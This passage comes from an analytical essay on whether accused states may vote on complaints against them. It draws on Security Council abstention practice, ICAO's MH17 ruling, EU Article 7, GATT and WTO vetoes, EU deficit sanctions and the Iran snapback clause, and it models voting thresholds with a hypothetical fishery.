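The duty binds both elected and permanent members, but it matters much more for the five permanent ones, since no elected member can block a decision alone. An abstention under this rule does not count as a veto. Sievers and Daws (2020), in *Voting on resolution 2504 (2020), on Syrian humanitarian access*, note that governments widely accepted this point from the outset, even while they disagreed about voluntary abstentions.

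Decisions under Chapter VII, which covers sanctions and military action, are exempt. A permanent member accused of wrongdoing should therefore lose its vote when the Council wants to investigate or recommend something, but keep it when the Council wants to punish. This makes some sense, since the Council can hold an inquiry without using force but could not make a great power obey by outvoting it.

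In the early years, members sometimes abstained as the rule required, but the Council avoided ruling that they had to. In February 1946 Syria and Lebanon asked it to deal with the French and British troops in their territory. Some members wanted a procedural vote on whether this was a dispute, because otherwise a permanent member could veto the decision and escape the duty to abstain. The United Nations' *Article 27*, an official record of early practice, shows that the Council decided not to vote on the question. France and Britain denied that there was a dispute but offered to abstain anyway, and the Council accepted the offer without settling the principle.

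The next year Britain accused Albania over mines that had damaged two British warships in the Corfu Channel. Britain voted to set up a committee to examine the facts, after the Council's President said that this step did not fall under Chapter VI, but abstained on two later resolutions about the case. India and Pakistan went furthest in following the rule. From 1950 to 1953, whichever of them sat on the Council abstained from every vote on their dispute over Kashmir. Argentina was the last member to follow the rule expressly, in 1960, when it didn't vote on Israel's abduction of the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann from Buenos Aires.

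After that the rule fell out of use. *Must Russia Abstain on Security Council Votes Regarding the Ukraine Crisis?* (Chappell and Svoboda, 2022) gives several examples. In 1983 the Soviet Union vetoed an investigation into its shooting down of a Korean airliner. In 1992 Libya argued that Britain, France and the United States could not vote on a resolution about the bombing of airliners because they were its accusers, but all three voted. The British representative, who was the Council's President that month, later explained that the Council had not been dealing with a dispute.

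The rule applied about as clearly as it could to a March 2014 draft resolution on Russia's plan to annex Crimea. Sievers and Daws (2017), in *Vote on Ukraine/Crimea in context of Article 27(3)*, point out that the text called for the peaceful resolution of "this dispute", which put it under Chapter VI. Russia vetoed it, and nobody at the meeting said Russia should have abstained.

### Russia's veto of February 2022

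On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it vetoed a Security Council resolution that deplored its aggression. Eleven members voted in favour, two more than necessary, and China, India and the United Arab Emirates abstained. The resolution would have passed if Russia had also abstained. Only Norway said that Russia should have done so, and it spoke after the vote. Under the Council's practice, anyone who challenges a member's right to vote must do so before the vote.

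It isn't clear that the rule applied, though. Trahan (2023), in *The Role of the UN Security Council & General Assembly in Responding*, reports that the sponsors apparently drafted the resolution under Chapter VII and moved it to Chapter VI at the last minute. They left in wording from the earlier version, including a paragraph in which the Council "decides" that Russia shall withdraw its forces. Diplomats still disagree about which chapter the resolution belonged to.

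Under the Charter, the sponsors could either recommend that Russia withdraw, with a good argument that Russia had no vote on the recommendation, or order it to withdraw, which Russia could veto. A recommendation alone would have added little, because the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, passed one a week later by 141 votes to 5.

The duty to abstain is probably still valid law, though some lawyers think it has lapsed through disuse, because the Council has ignored it for decades and how parties apply a treaty can change its meaning. But governments have kept invoking the rule, though usually from outside the Council or after the vote. Ukraine called its neglect "a disgrace" in 2016, and Germany said in 2023 that Russia's veto had violated it. States would hardly complain about violations of a rule they had agreed to abolish. *Revitalizing the obligatory abstention rule in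 the UN Security Council* (Kato, 2025) also concludes that the rule is still valid. However, permanent members have so far lost nothing by ignoring it.

Peters (2023), in *The war in Ukraine and legal limitations on Russian vetoes*, goes further. She argues that the Charter obliges members to vote in good faith, and that a state abuses its veto when it shields its own obvious aggression. On her view, the other members should treat such a veto as an abstention if the resolution falls under Chapter VI. The Council's President would have to declare a resolution adopted over a permanent member's objection, and the other permanent members would have to go along with it, knowing that the Council might one day ignore their own vetoes in the same way. Peters concedes that governments have prudential reasons for not having tried it.

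### The biological weapons complaint of 2022

Under Article VI of the Biological Weapons Convention, any party that finds another in breach can complain to the Security Council and should supply all the evidence it has. All parties promise to cooperate with any investigation the Council starts. During the negotiations, someone suggested that the permanent members give up their veto over such investigations, but the convention does not include this proposal.

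Nobody used Article VI until 2022. In March of that year Russia claimed that the United States was running a biological weapons programme in Ukrainian laboratories. The United States denied it, and the UN's disarmament chief said the organisation knew of no such programme. Russia sent the United States and Ukraine written questions in June and then called a formal meeting of the convention's members. Eighty-nine states attended in September and reached no agreement. On 24 October Russia lodged its complaint, with a draft resolution that would have set up a commission of inquiry.

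All fifteen members of the Council would have sat on this commission, which would have had four weeks to report. The accuser and one of the two accused governments would therefore have helped establish the facts. Ukraine, the other accused government, had no seat on the Council and so would have had no part in running the inquiry.

The Council voted on 2 November:

| | Members |
|---|---|
| For | Russia, China |
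| Against | United States, United Kingdom, France |
| Abstained | All ten elected members |

A decision to investigate a dispute normally falls under Chapter VI, and this one wasn't procedural. Russia and the United States were plainly on opposite sides of a dispute. All four conditions seem to have been met, so both should have abstained, but neither did.

The Russian and American votes made no difference to the result. Without them, the draft would have had only one of the nine votes it needed, and Britain and France would still have opposed it. Several of the abstaining members, including Mexico and Brazil, said that Russia hadn't produced enough evidence. The United States could therefore have abstained, cited the rule and challenged Russia to do the same, without any risk that the draft would pass. But abstaining would have set a precedent for the next time someone accused the United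 States.

Suppose a complaint against the United States had been credible, nine members had supported an inquiry, and the other permanent members had abstained. An American vote against the inquiry would have blocked it, but the duty to abstain would have prevented that vote. The duty wouldn't have helped if Britain had voted against the inquiry in solidarity, and it wouldn't have applied to a later vote on sanctions if the inquiry had found a violation.

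### Who decides that a member is a party

In 1971 the International Court of Justice made it harder to apply the rule that parties to a dispute must abstain from certain Security Council votes. South Africa had argued that some members should have abstained from a resolution on its occupation of Namibia. The Court answered that the duty to abstain applies only once the Council has determined that a dispute exists and that particular members are parties to it. The Council had put Namibia on its agenda as a situation rather than a dispute, so no member had to abstain.

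If the Council has to vote on whether an accused permanent member must abstain, that member may be able to veto the decision. Another member could reply that the question is procedural and therefore not subject to veto, but the permanent members have traditionally claimed a second veto, over whether a question is procedural. This is called the "double veto". The legal scholar Andreas Zimmermann argues that it can't extend to the duty to abstain, because the duty would then never bind a permanent member. The Council has never tested his argument.

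Kato would let the draft resolution identify the parties. This avoids a separate vote, but it lets the resolution's sponsors decide who counts as a party, and they may have their own reasons to exclude a rival's vote. Trahan suggests that the General Assembly state its understanding of the rule in a resolution or ask the International Court of Justice for an opinion. A court would be a better choice than either the sponsors or the accused, but its opinion would only advise the Council, and the permanent members might ignore that too.

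States have also disagreed about who counts as a party. In 1951 Israel complained to the Council that Egypt was restricting shipping through the Suez Canal. Egypt replied that Britain, France, the Netherlands, Turkey and the United States had all sent it similar complaints, so all five were parties and had to abstain. The Council then had eleven members and needed seven votes, so it could not have decided anything without those five. They answered that the only parties were the state that had complained to the Council and the state it had complained about. All five voted for the resolution on 1 September.

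Egypt was right that these governments weren't neutral, but its definition would have stopped the Council from acting in the cases that many countries cared about. The fishing states would have the same problem. A, B, C and E all catch cod from the stock that F has overfished, so a broad definition would leave D, which hardly fishes, to decide alone. A narrow definition is therefore better, though it lets states with a stake in the outcome vote.

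### The ICAO Council and flight MH17

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, has a stricter and simpler rule. Its founding treaty, the Chicago Convention of 1944, lets a state bring a dispute about the convention to the organisation's Council of 36 governments. No Council member may vote on a dispute to which it is a party. The rule has no exception for serious cases and does not distinguish between a dispute and a situation, and no member has a veto.

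In July 2014 a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people on board. Australia and the Netherlands, which had lost many citizens, brought a case against Russia in March 2022 under the convention's ban on using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. Russia denied responsibility and took part in the proceedings until it withdrew in June 2024. In May 2025 the ICAO Council found that Russia had violated the convention.

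Russia had lost its seat on the Council in a 2022 election, so the rule did not affect it. The rule excluded Australia, which had a seat. It did not exclude Malaysia, whose airline had operated the plane, because Malaysia hadn't joined the case.

The 36 governments may not have judged Russia impartially during its war in Ukraine, but the convention allows an appeal. Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice in September 2025. Under the convention, the appeal suspends the decision until the Court rules. In July 2025, after examining the evidence in a separate case, the judges of the European Court of Human Rights also held Russia responsible for shooting down the plane. This is some reassurance that the governments didn't simply vote against an unpopular state.

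In 2018 the ICAO Council voted by secret ballot in a dispute between Qatar and several of its neighbours, without any discussion among its members. The neighbours appealed, complaining that this was unfair. The International Court of Justice rejected the complaint in 2020. It required that the parties be heard, and both sides had been able to present full arguments in writing and in person, so the Council's members did not have to discuss the case before voting.

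### Poland, Hungary and Article 7

The European Union (EU) also bars the accused from voting, but its experience shows that this achieves little if the accused has one reliable ally.

Under Article 7 of the EU's founding treaty, a government accused of breaching the Union's values, such as the rule of law, has a right to answer before the member governments make a finding against it, but its vote does not count. The governments can find a clear risk of a serious breach by a four-fifths majority, or a serious and persistent breach by unanimity. Both findings also need the European Parliament's consent. Only after the second finding can the governments suspend the accused's rights, including its right to vote on EU laws. The suspension itself needs only a qualified majority under the treaty, although Genovese (2026), in *MEPs on track to end article 7 'nuclear option' against Hungary*, writes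 that it needs unanimity.

The European Commission started the procedure against Poland in 2017, and the Parliament started it against Hungary in 2018. Both cases concerned the independence of judges, among other things. The Polish and Hungarian governments promised to block findings against each other, which they could do even though neither could vote in its own case. The Mosul opinion has the same weakness, because it took the veto from the disputants but left it with their allies.

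Some lawyers suggested hearing the two cases together, so that neither government could vote in either case. But the treaty excludes only "the Member State in question", which would have been hard to read as including a second state accused in a separate case.

The alliance doesn't fully explain the outcome, because no single ally could have blocked the first finding, that a clear risk existed. Yet by May 2025 ministers had held eight hearings on Hungary without ever voting, according to European Movement Ireland's *Just the Facts* (2025). bne IntelliNews' *Hungary nears exit from Article 7 procedure after Magyar-Metsola talks* attributes this to a lack of support among the member states. Many governments may have seen little point in a first finding if the second would be vetoed, or may not have wanted to set a precedent that could be used against them.

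The EU had more success withholding money. In December 2022 the governments suspended about €6.3 billion of Hungary's funding under a separate law that required only a qualified majority, so one ally couldn't block the decision.

In November 2025, the European Parliament again urged the governments to act, by 415 votes to 193 (European Parliament, *Text adopted by Parliament, single reading*, 2025). They had not done so when Hungarian voters removed Viktor Orbán's government on 12 April 2026, giving Péter Magyar's Tisza party a landslide victory (Wahl, *Hungary*, 2026). In June, Magyar asked Ireland, which was about to take over the chair of the EU's ministerial meetings, to help close the case (The Jordan Times, *Hungary seeks Irish help to end EU censure proceedings*).

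In early September 2026 the case was still open. Genovese reports that members of the Parliament planned to visit Hungary in late October and expected to decide by early 2027 whether to withdraw the procedure. Their checklist includes the repeal of a law that restricts children's access to material about homosexuality and gender transition, which the new government had not done. Withdrawal needs a two-thirds majority. The Parliament's largest group, the European People's Party, favours withdrawal and includes Magyar's party. Article 7 keeps an accused government out of the vote among ministers, but its party colleagues can still vote in the Parliament. Sandro Gozi, a liberal member, warned that closing the case without real changes would look like "just a political decision".

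Poland's case ended in much the same way in 2024, after a change of government. The other governments have not decided in either case whether a breach occurred.

### Whether to let the accused vote

The table compares the arrangements. "One ally" means a single government other than the accused.

| Decision | Can the accused vote? | Can one ally block it? |
|---|---|---|
| League Council, under the Mosul opinion | Yes, but its vote doesn't count | Yes |
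| Security Council, Chapter VI | Not on paper, but it does in practice | Yes, if a permanent member |
| Security Council, Chapter VII | Yes, with a veto if a permanent member | Yes, if a permanent member |
| ICAO Council | No | No |
| EU, clear risk of a breach | No | No |
| EU, serious and persistent breach | No | Yes |

Governments that want the accused to vote usually appeal to consent. A state is bound only by what it has accepted, and Turkey had not clearly accepted that others could draw its border. But a state can consent in advance by joining an agreement that states the voting rule. The states that signed the Chicago Convention knew they might have to sit out a vote. The consent argument is therefore a reason to write the rule down before any state is accused.

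Excluding a powerful party is harder. The Soviet Union would not have joined the UN without a veto, and the US Senate would probably not have approved the Charter without one. Japan left the League when its vote stopped counting. An agreement that a great power leaves may be less useful than one it can partly obstruct. If the fishery can't survive without F, the other five may have to give F some say over how they respond to a breach, but they don't have to give it a say over whether the breach happened. The permanent members accepted roughly this division in 1945 but have since taken back the say they gave up. F's exclusion from that decision should therefore not depend on F's cooperation or on a vote it can block.

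The accused may also reasonably fear a hostile majority. A, B, C and E would all like a share of F's quota, and they could find F in breach to divide it up. Giving F a vote would do little to prevent this, since F would lose four to one even if D abstained. F would be much safer with a right to see the evidence and an appeal to judges who don't fish. Requiring more than a bare majority would also help.

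An agreement should exclude the accuser too. A will vote for a finding as predictably as F will vote against one, and if the agreement excludes only F, critics can say that A is judging its own case. The ICAO rule and the Charter each exclude both sides.

Excluding both sides can be abused. If each new complaint takes away its target's vote, F can accuse B, C and D of something the day before the meeting and leave only E to judge the original complaint. The agreement should therefore treat only the states named in the original complaint as parties, and fix that list on the day the complaint arrives. Counter-accusations can go ahead as separate cases, each with its own list of states that may not vote. If the members disagree about who belongs on a list, a non-member such as a court or an independent chair should decide.

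## Voting rules and vetoes

If the six fishing states agree that F may not vote on its own case, they still have to decide how many of the other five must support a finding and what happens to F if the vote falls short.

### One vote, three votes or all of them

Suppose, as before, that each of the five has an 80 percent chance of recognising a real breach and a 10 percent chance of seeing one that didn't happen, and that each judges independently. The table shows how often they would find F in breach under five rules. The last two rules let F vote, and F always votes no. The two columns on the right assume that B is F's ally and also votes no whatever the evidence.

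| Votes needed | F innocent | F guilty | F innocent, B loyal | F guilty, B loyal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 41% | 99.97% | 34% | 99.8% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 94% | 0.4% | 82% |
| All five | 0.001% | 33% | 0 | 0 |
| Four of six, with F voting | 0.05% | 74% | 0.01% | 41% |
| All six, with F voting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When no ally has a vote, a three-of-five rule makes fewer errors of both kinds than any single state. One state alone would wrongly condemn an innocent F 10 percent of the time and miss 20 percent of real breaches. Requiring three of five votes reduces these figures to 0.9 and 6 percent, because independent judges seldom make the same mistake. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved in 1785 that a majority is more reliable than a single voter if voters are independent and each is more often right than wrong.

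Letting F vote and requiring four of six has the same effect as excluding F and requiring four of the other five, so F's vote only raises the threshold.

The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose F is as likely to be guilty as innocent. Moving from three votes to four prevents a false finding in about 0.8 percent of innocent cases but lets F escape in another 20 percent of guilty ones, so it is worthwhile only if a false finding is at least 25 times as bad as a missed breach. Moving from two votes to three is worthwhile if a false finding is at least 0.7 times as bad. D, which thinks a false finding is nine times as bad as a missed breach, should therefore want three votes, and A, which thinks a missed breach is four times as bad as a false finding, should want two. Their preferred rules differ by only one vote, even though A needed to be only 20 percent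 sure of a breach and D needed to be 90 percent sure.

B's loyalty does the most damage under the strictest rules. It makes unanimity impossible, as Poland and Hungary's loyalty to each other did in the EU, and it almost halves the detection rate when four of six must agree. When three of five must agree, the others still detect 82 percent of real breaches.

The five states will rarely be as independent as the table assumes. Suppose that half the time they all rely on the same satellite report, so they are all right or all wrong. Under a three-of-five rule, false findings then rise from 0.9 to 5.4 percent, and detection falls to 87 percent. If they always rely on the same report, every rule that excludes F gives 10 percent false findings and 80 percent detection, however many states vote.

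Votes cast for political reasons can also go against F. If two of the five voters want F's quota and always vote yes, an innocent F will be condemned 27 percent of the time under a three-of-five rule. Requiring four of five would reduce this to about 3 percent and still catch 90 percent of real breaches. But under that rule, a single ally of F would reduce detection to 41 percent. The drafters therefore have to guess whether the accused is more likely to have opponents or allies among the voters, without knowing who the accused will be.

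### When a vote falls short

Under all five rules, F goes free if the vote fails. The states could instead agree that an inspectors' report of a breach stands unless enough states vote to reject it. Suppose either decision takes four votes out of five, and two states abstain to avoid a quarrel. The other three can't make a finding under the ordinary rule or prevent one under the reversed rule.

The two extremes are positive consensus, under which a decision passes only if no member objects, and reverse consensus, under which a decision stands unless every member agrees to reject it. World trade law has tried both. Under reverse consensus, the state that complained would have to vote against a decision in its own favor, so in practice nobody can stop the decision, and the vote does not correct the inspectors' errors.

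### Trade rulings before 1995

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) governed much of world trade from 1948 until the WTO replaced it in 1995. A government with a complaint could ask for a panel of experts, usually three or five, to rule on it. But members took every decision by positive consensus, so the accused government, as a member, could block the appointment of the panel, the adoption of its report (which bound nobody until it was adopted) and any trade sanctions.

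Governments did use this veto. Raghavan (1989), in *U.S. BLOCKS ADOPTION OF PANEL RULING AGAINST ITS TRADE LAW*, reported that the United States had just blocked a panel ruling for the fifth time. The panel had found that Section 337, an American law on patent disputes, discriminated against imported goods. The United States eventually gave way, and the WTO database of old reports lists the ruling as adopted.

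The WTO's *GATT disputes* counts 136 reports over the whole period. Members adopted 96 of them, or 71 percent. The losing government blocked 28, about one in five, and most of the other 12 never came up for adoption.

Compliance was better than these figures suggest. Hudec, Kennedy and Sgarbossa (1993), in *A Statistical Profile of GATT Dispute Settlement Cases*, traced all 207 complaints they could find from 1948 to 1989. Panels or members ruled on 88 and found a violation in 68. The researchers knew what happened next in 67 of those cases:

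- In 37, the government removed the measure in direct response to the ruling.
- In eight, the measure disappeared for other reasons.
- In 15, the complaining state got part of what it wanted.
- In seven, it got nothing, or got relief only by giving in to the other side's demands.

Ninety percent of these rulings ended reasonably well for the winner, although the loser could have vetoed every one. The figure leaves out complaints that never reached a ruling, including nine that the researchers judged valid but the complaining state dropped because it expected no effective response. It also can't include complaints that governments never filed because they expected a veto.

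Hudec (1999), in *The New WTO Dispute Settlement Procedure*, attributes governments' restraint in using the veto to political will. The largest traders wanted a system of rules that would bind others, and each veto made that system less useful to the government that cast it. What happened after 1990 supports his explanation. By the end of that year governments had agreed on a new procedure with no veto, so a veto could no longer damage the system they would use in future. On Hudec's provisional count, 12 of the last 29 rulings were not adopted, including six of the last nine. The later WTO count is worse, with members adopting only 11 of the 27 reports issued from 1990 to 1995.

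The governments gave up the veto as part of a deal to restrain American sanctions, not because they had become more willing to lose. In December 1988 they had considered giving it up and decided to keep it. But a law passed that year had greatly expanded Section 301, under which the United States decided for itself that another country was trading unfairly and then punished it. When the other members protested, the United States replied that GATT rulings were too slow and too easy to block. Within a year they had outlined a deal in which the others would accept a procedure without a veto and the United States would accept a legal duty not to impose sanctions on its own judgement. Hudec thinks the governments accepted a more distant harm to avoid an immediate one, and he predicted in 1999 that they would sometimes refuse to comply with the new rulings too.

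### How the veto returned

Under the WTO's rules, a panel report takes effect unless all WTO members agree to reject it or one of the parties appeals. Appeals go to the Appellate Body, which has seven seats and needs three people to hear a case. Its reports also take effect unless all WTO members reject them. WTO members have never rejected either kind of report.

Appointments to the Appellate Body, however, still require positive consensus, so any WTO member can block them. The United States blocked every appointment from 2017, and on 11 December 2019 the number of serving Appellate Body members fell below three. The EEAS's *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (2026) gives that as the date on which the WTO stopped guaranteeing a binding ruling. A panel report can't take effect while an appeal is pending, so a government that loses can stop the case by appealing to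 a body with no members, which trade lawyers call an appeal into the void.

The head of the WTO's legal division counted 25 such appeals, four of them in the past year, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). Losing governments blocked 28 reports in the GATT's 48 years, while these 25 appeals came in less than seven years. The totals aren't strictly comparable because governments bring more cases to the WTO than they brought to the GATT. Many losing governments have also chosen not to appeal.

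The United States has itself appealed a panel ruling, against tax credits in its Inflation Reduction Act, to the WTO Appellate Body, which cannot hear the case because the United States keeps blocking appointments. Kanth (2026), in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*, reports that on 24 February the United States blocked for the 95th time a proposal to fill the seats.

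The United States argues that the Appellate Body went beyond the treaties and created obligations that members had never accepted, and says it has identified 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. Whatever their merits, reverse consensus made any misreading of a treaty hard to correct, because members could reject a ruling only if the winner agreed. They could also adopt a correct interpretation by a three-quarters vote, but they have never done so. Refusing to appoint judges was one of the few ways left to put pressure on the Appellate Body. But it prevents every appeal from being heard, including those unrelated to the 56 examples, and gives the United States a veto whenever it loses.

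As a substitute, other members have agreed to send appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitrators drawn at random from a pool of ten. The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* puts the arrangement's membership at 62, with 60.4 percent of world trade. The United States has not joined. In 2021 the EU gave itself the power to retaliate against a government that appeals to the WTO's defunct Appellate Body and refuses arbitration. This discourages such appeals, but it also lets the EU impose sanctions without a binding ruling, a practice that the bargain over Section 301 was supposed to end.

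The void also affects cases in which nobody has appealed. A panel issued its report on Türkiye's restrictions on Chinese electric cars in July 2026, and both governments have since asked the members to postpone adopting it while they negotiate. USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026) explains that under an earlier postponement, members could still adopt the report later by reverse consensus unless either party appealed first. Each side therefore negotiates knowing that the loser can block adoption of the ruling by appealing.

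On 24 November 2026, Colombia asked on behalf of 132 members for the Appellate Body's seats to be filled. It was the 102nd such request, and the United States again refused. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) records that members had recently discussed whether to make panel reports final. This would stop members from blocking a report by appealing to the empty Appellate Body, but it would also leave no check on a panel's mistakes. An agreement doesn't look close, as Trade β Blog's *WTO reform talks from 2022* (2026) found no reported movement on any part of dispute settlement since December 2024.

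At the same November meeting, Brazil requested a panel on American duties of 25 and 12.5 percent imposed under Section 301. The United States objected, but an objection can only delay the panel, which is established automatically if Brazil requests it a second time. If Brazil wins, however, the United States can block the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case. Around 1990, members agreed to give up the losing party's veto in exchange for an end to unilateral American action under Section 301, but both are now back in use.

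### France, Germany and the deficit rules

EU governments have promised to keep their budget deficits below 3 percent of GDP. If one exceeds the limit, the European Commission, the EU's executive, recommends a response, and the member states' finance ministers vote on it. Countries that use the euro can eventually be fined.

By 2003 both France and Germany were over the limit. In November the Commission recommended that the ministers find the two countries' corrective measures inadequate and order both governments to make further cuts, the last stage before sanctions. Each decision needed two thirds of the weighted votes. A government couldn't vote on its own case, but France and Germany could vote on each other's. With support from several other governments, they defeated the recommendations, and the ministers put both procedures on hold.

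The Commission sued, and in July 2004 the European Court of Justice annulled the ministers' conclusions because the treaty didn't allow them to suspend the procedure and write their own recommendations. But the Court held that it could not annul the failed votes, because ministers take no decision when a proposal falls short of the required majority. Nobody has to give reasons for a failed vote and no court can review it, so in this respect it helps the accused more than an acquittal does.

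The euro's debt crisis led the EU to change the default, so that a sanction proposed by the Commission now takes effect unless a qualified majority of ministers votes it down. EUbusiness reported that the original plan gave ministers ten days to do so. Seng and Biesenbender (2012) place Christine Lagarde, who had recently been France's finance minister, at one end of the debate, representing the view that enforcement should remain a political choice. At the other end was the Commission, which wanted far-reaching reform. The Commission largely won, and the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1173/2011 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011) says that the ministers' role in sanctions "should be limited". A Council of the EU summary describes a fine of 0.2 percent of GDP for a country that fails to correct its deficit, with a maximum of 0.5 percent if the failure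 persists.

In 2003 France and Germany needed allies with only a little over a third of the weighted votes, but under the reversed rule they would have needed a qualified majority on their side. The 2011 change covered sanctions but not the earlier finding that a deficit is excessive, which still needs an ordinary majority under the EU treaty. In a separate 2012 treaty, governments that use the euro promised to support the Commission at that stage too, unless a qualified majority of them opposed it.

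*The Reverse Majority Voting under the ‘Six Pack’* (2014) asked in its subtitle whether the reform was a bad turn for the Union. One difficulty is that the EU treaty gives the decision on fines to the ministers, so a law that allows fines without a majority arguably changes the treaty without amending it.

In practice, the pressure moved from the ministers to the Commission. In July 2016 the ministers agreed that Spain and Portugal had failed to take effective action on their deficits, which obliged the Commission to propose a fine. It proposed zero, and the ministers let that stand. Two months earlier, Commission president Jean-Claude Juncker had been asked why France received so much leeway and answered that it was because it was France. A reversed vote protects a proposal only after the Commission has made it, and a large country can lobby the Commission more easily than it can win over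 most of the finance ministers.

### The snapback clause

In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work, and the other parties (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the EU) agreed to lift sanctions. The Western governments wanted a way to bring the UN's sanctions back if Iran cheated, but Russia or China could veto an ordinary Security Council resolution to do so. The negotiators therefore agreed that the Council would vote on whether to keep the sanctions lifted, so a veto would restore them.

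Resolution 2231, which put the deal into UN law, set out the timetable:

- On day 0, a participant in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance" of a commitment.
- By day 10, any member of the Council may propose a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If nobody has, the Council's President must.
- By day 30, the Council votes. The resolution needs nine votes and no veto from a permanent member.
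- At midnight GMT after day 30, the old sanctions return unless the resolution has passed.

The complaining state doesn't have to prove anything, and nobody determines whether a breach occurred. Britain, France and the United States could each send the notice and then veto the resolution. This is close to the first row of the table, where any one member is enough.

The main protection against misuse of snapback was that a government using it was likely to lose the whole agreement, because Iran had stated in the deal that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop keeping its commitments. This may help explain why Britain, France and Germany waited so long. Iran began openly exceeding the deal's limits in 2019, after the United States had left and restored its own sanctions, but the three governments did not use the clause until August 2025, seven weeks before it was due to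 expire.

### Who could start the clock

The United States tried first, notifying the Security Council of Iran's non-performance on 20 August 2020, although it had announced in May 2018 that it was leaving the deal. It argued that Resolution 2231 still listed it by name as a participant. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members opposed the move on the grounds that a state that had left the deal was no longer a participant.

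The clause did not specify who should settle this. Indonesia, which held the Council's presidency that month, said it could not act because the members disagreed, and no resolution came to a vote. In September the United States declared that the sanctions had returned. Hardly any government treated them as in force, and in February 2021 the new American administration withdrew the claim.

The American reading of the text was not absurd, but it would have let a state enforce a bargain it had stopped keeping. Resolution 2231 could have prevented the dispute by stating whether a participant that leaves the deal keeps its right to complain. Because it did not, the snapback clause was automatic only if Security Council members already agreed that the state invoking it was entitled to do so.

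### August and September 2025

Britain, France and Germany had stayed in the deal, so their standing was much stronger. They sent their notice on 28 August 2025. South Korea, which took over the presidency in September, put forward the required resolution, and the Council voted on 19 September. UN News gives the result:

| | Members |
|---|---|
| For keeping the sanctions lifted | Algeria, China, Pakistan, Russia |
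| Against | Denmark, France, Greece, Panama, Sierra Leone, Slovenia, Somalia, United Kingdom, United States |
| Abstained | Guyana, South Korea |

South Korea submitted the draft because the clause required the Council's President to do so, and then abstained in the vote. The resolution was five votes short, so nobody needed to veto it. The default decided the outcome, because if the Council had instead voted on an ordinary resolution to impose sanctions, the same nine governments could have supplied just enough votes, but Russia and China could have vetoed it.

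China and Russia then proposed extending the deal and Resolution 2231 by six months, to April 2026, according to Scoop's *UN Security Council Blocks China-Russia Resolution On Iran Sanctions* (2025). The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* shows that each member voted on 26 September as it had a week before. The sanctions returned the following evening, New York time. Russia was due to take over the presidency on 1 October, too late to delay any of the votes.

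Iran said the move had no legal basis, according to the Jewish Virtual Library. In October, Iran, Russia and China told the UN that the three Europeans' notice was void and that Resolution 2231 had expired on the 18th, along with all its restrictions. They argued that the Europeans had not properly used the deal's dispute procedure, which was meant to come first, and had broken their commitments by failing to give Iran the promised economic relief.

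These objections have some basis. The deal called for a complaining state to make good-faith efforts to exhaust that procedure. The Europeans had opened it in January 2020 and believed they had done enough. But Resolution 2231 made the return of sanctions depend on a notice and a failed vote, and both had occurred. Russia and China had also taken part in the votes. The Europeans have the better case on the text, but no court has ruled on it.

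In 2020 nearly the whole Council rejected the notice, and the sanctions had no practical effect. In 2025 the Council was divided. Western governments and many others applied the restored sanctions, while Russia and China treated them as void. Both countries also kept an ordinary veto over the bodies that make sanctions work, and used it to end the panel of experts in September 2026.

### Building a reversed rule into an agreement

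The fishing states could use a milder form of reversal, in which inspectors report on F's catch and the report stands unless three of four states reject it. Neither F nor its accuser, A, may vote. If the inspectors are as accurate as any one state, and they and the four states all judge independently, the chance of a finding against F is 0.5 percent when F is innocent and 78 percent when F is guilty. If B is F's ally and always votes to reject, the chance of detecting a breach falls to 72 percent. Under the ordinary rule of three out of five, the same ally reduced detection from 94 to 82 percent. The reversed rule gives an ally less power, but detection cannot exceed the 80 percent of breaches that the inspectors report.

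It also fails if F can keep the inspectors from being appointed. If appointments need everyone's agreement, F can block them and avoid a vote altogether. The agreement could keep each inspector in office until a successor arrives, or let an outsider, such as the head of an international court, fill any seat that stays empty for more than 60 days. It should protect the inspectors' budget in the same way. But members who think the inspectors are inventing rules also need a remedy less drastic than leaving the posts empty. The agreement could let a large majority correct an interpretation for future cases without reopening old ones.

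The states should also write down who may file a complaint, whether a state that has left the agreement or stopped keeping to it still may, and who decides when they disagree. The clock should start when the complaint reaches a named official who has no power to refuse it. The penalty should be small enough that a state is willing to use it. If the only penalty for F's extra 4,000 tonnes is the end of the fishery agreement, A will probably put off complaining, as the Europeans did for six years.

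## Deadlines, interim measures and mistaken findings

If a complaint against F takes three years to decide, F can overfish for three more seasons, but inspectors may not have time to count the fish if the decision is made in three weeks. The other states therefore need a procedure fast enough to deter cheating and slow enough to be accurate, and a way to limit the damage when it goes wrong.

### What delay and haste cost

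Suppose that F lands 4,000 tonnes too much every year until its case ends, and that the case has an 80 percent chance of ending in a finding against it. F values next year's fish at 90 percent of this year's, and the only penalty is a cut in its later quota. To make cheating unprofitable, the cut must be at least

S = g(1 + δ + … + δᵀ⁻¹)/(qδᵀ)

where g is the yearly excess, T the number of years the case takes, q the chance of a finding, and δ the weight F puts on next year.

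| Length of the case | Smallest cut that deters F |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 5,600 tonnes |
| 3 years | 18,600 tonnes |
| 5 years | 34,700 tonnes |

After a five-year case, F would have to stop fishing for about three and a half years. It would probably leave the agreement instead, so larger penalties can't fully make up for slow decisions.

In the WTO, a government that loses a case usually only has to stop what it was doing. The United States put tariffs of up to 30 percent on imported steel in March 2002. The Appellate Body ruled against the tariffs in November 2003, and the United States lifted them the next month. American steelmakers had received more than 20 months of protection, and their government paid no compensation for it.

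Deciding quickly makes mistaken findings more likely. Suppose that one season's inspection wrongly shows a breach 10 percent of the time and misses a real one 20 percent of the time. If the states go by the majority of three seasons' results, and the errors are independent, those figures fall to 2.8 and 10.4 percent. But if F is in breach, it will take another 8,000 tonnes while they wait.

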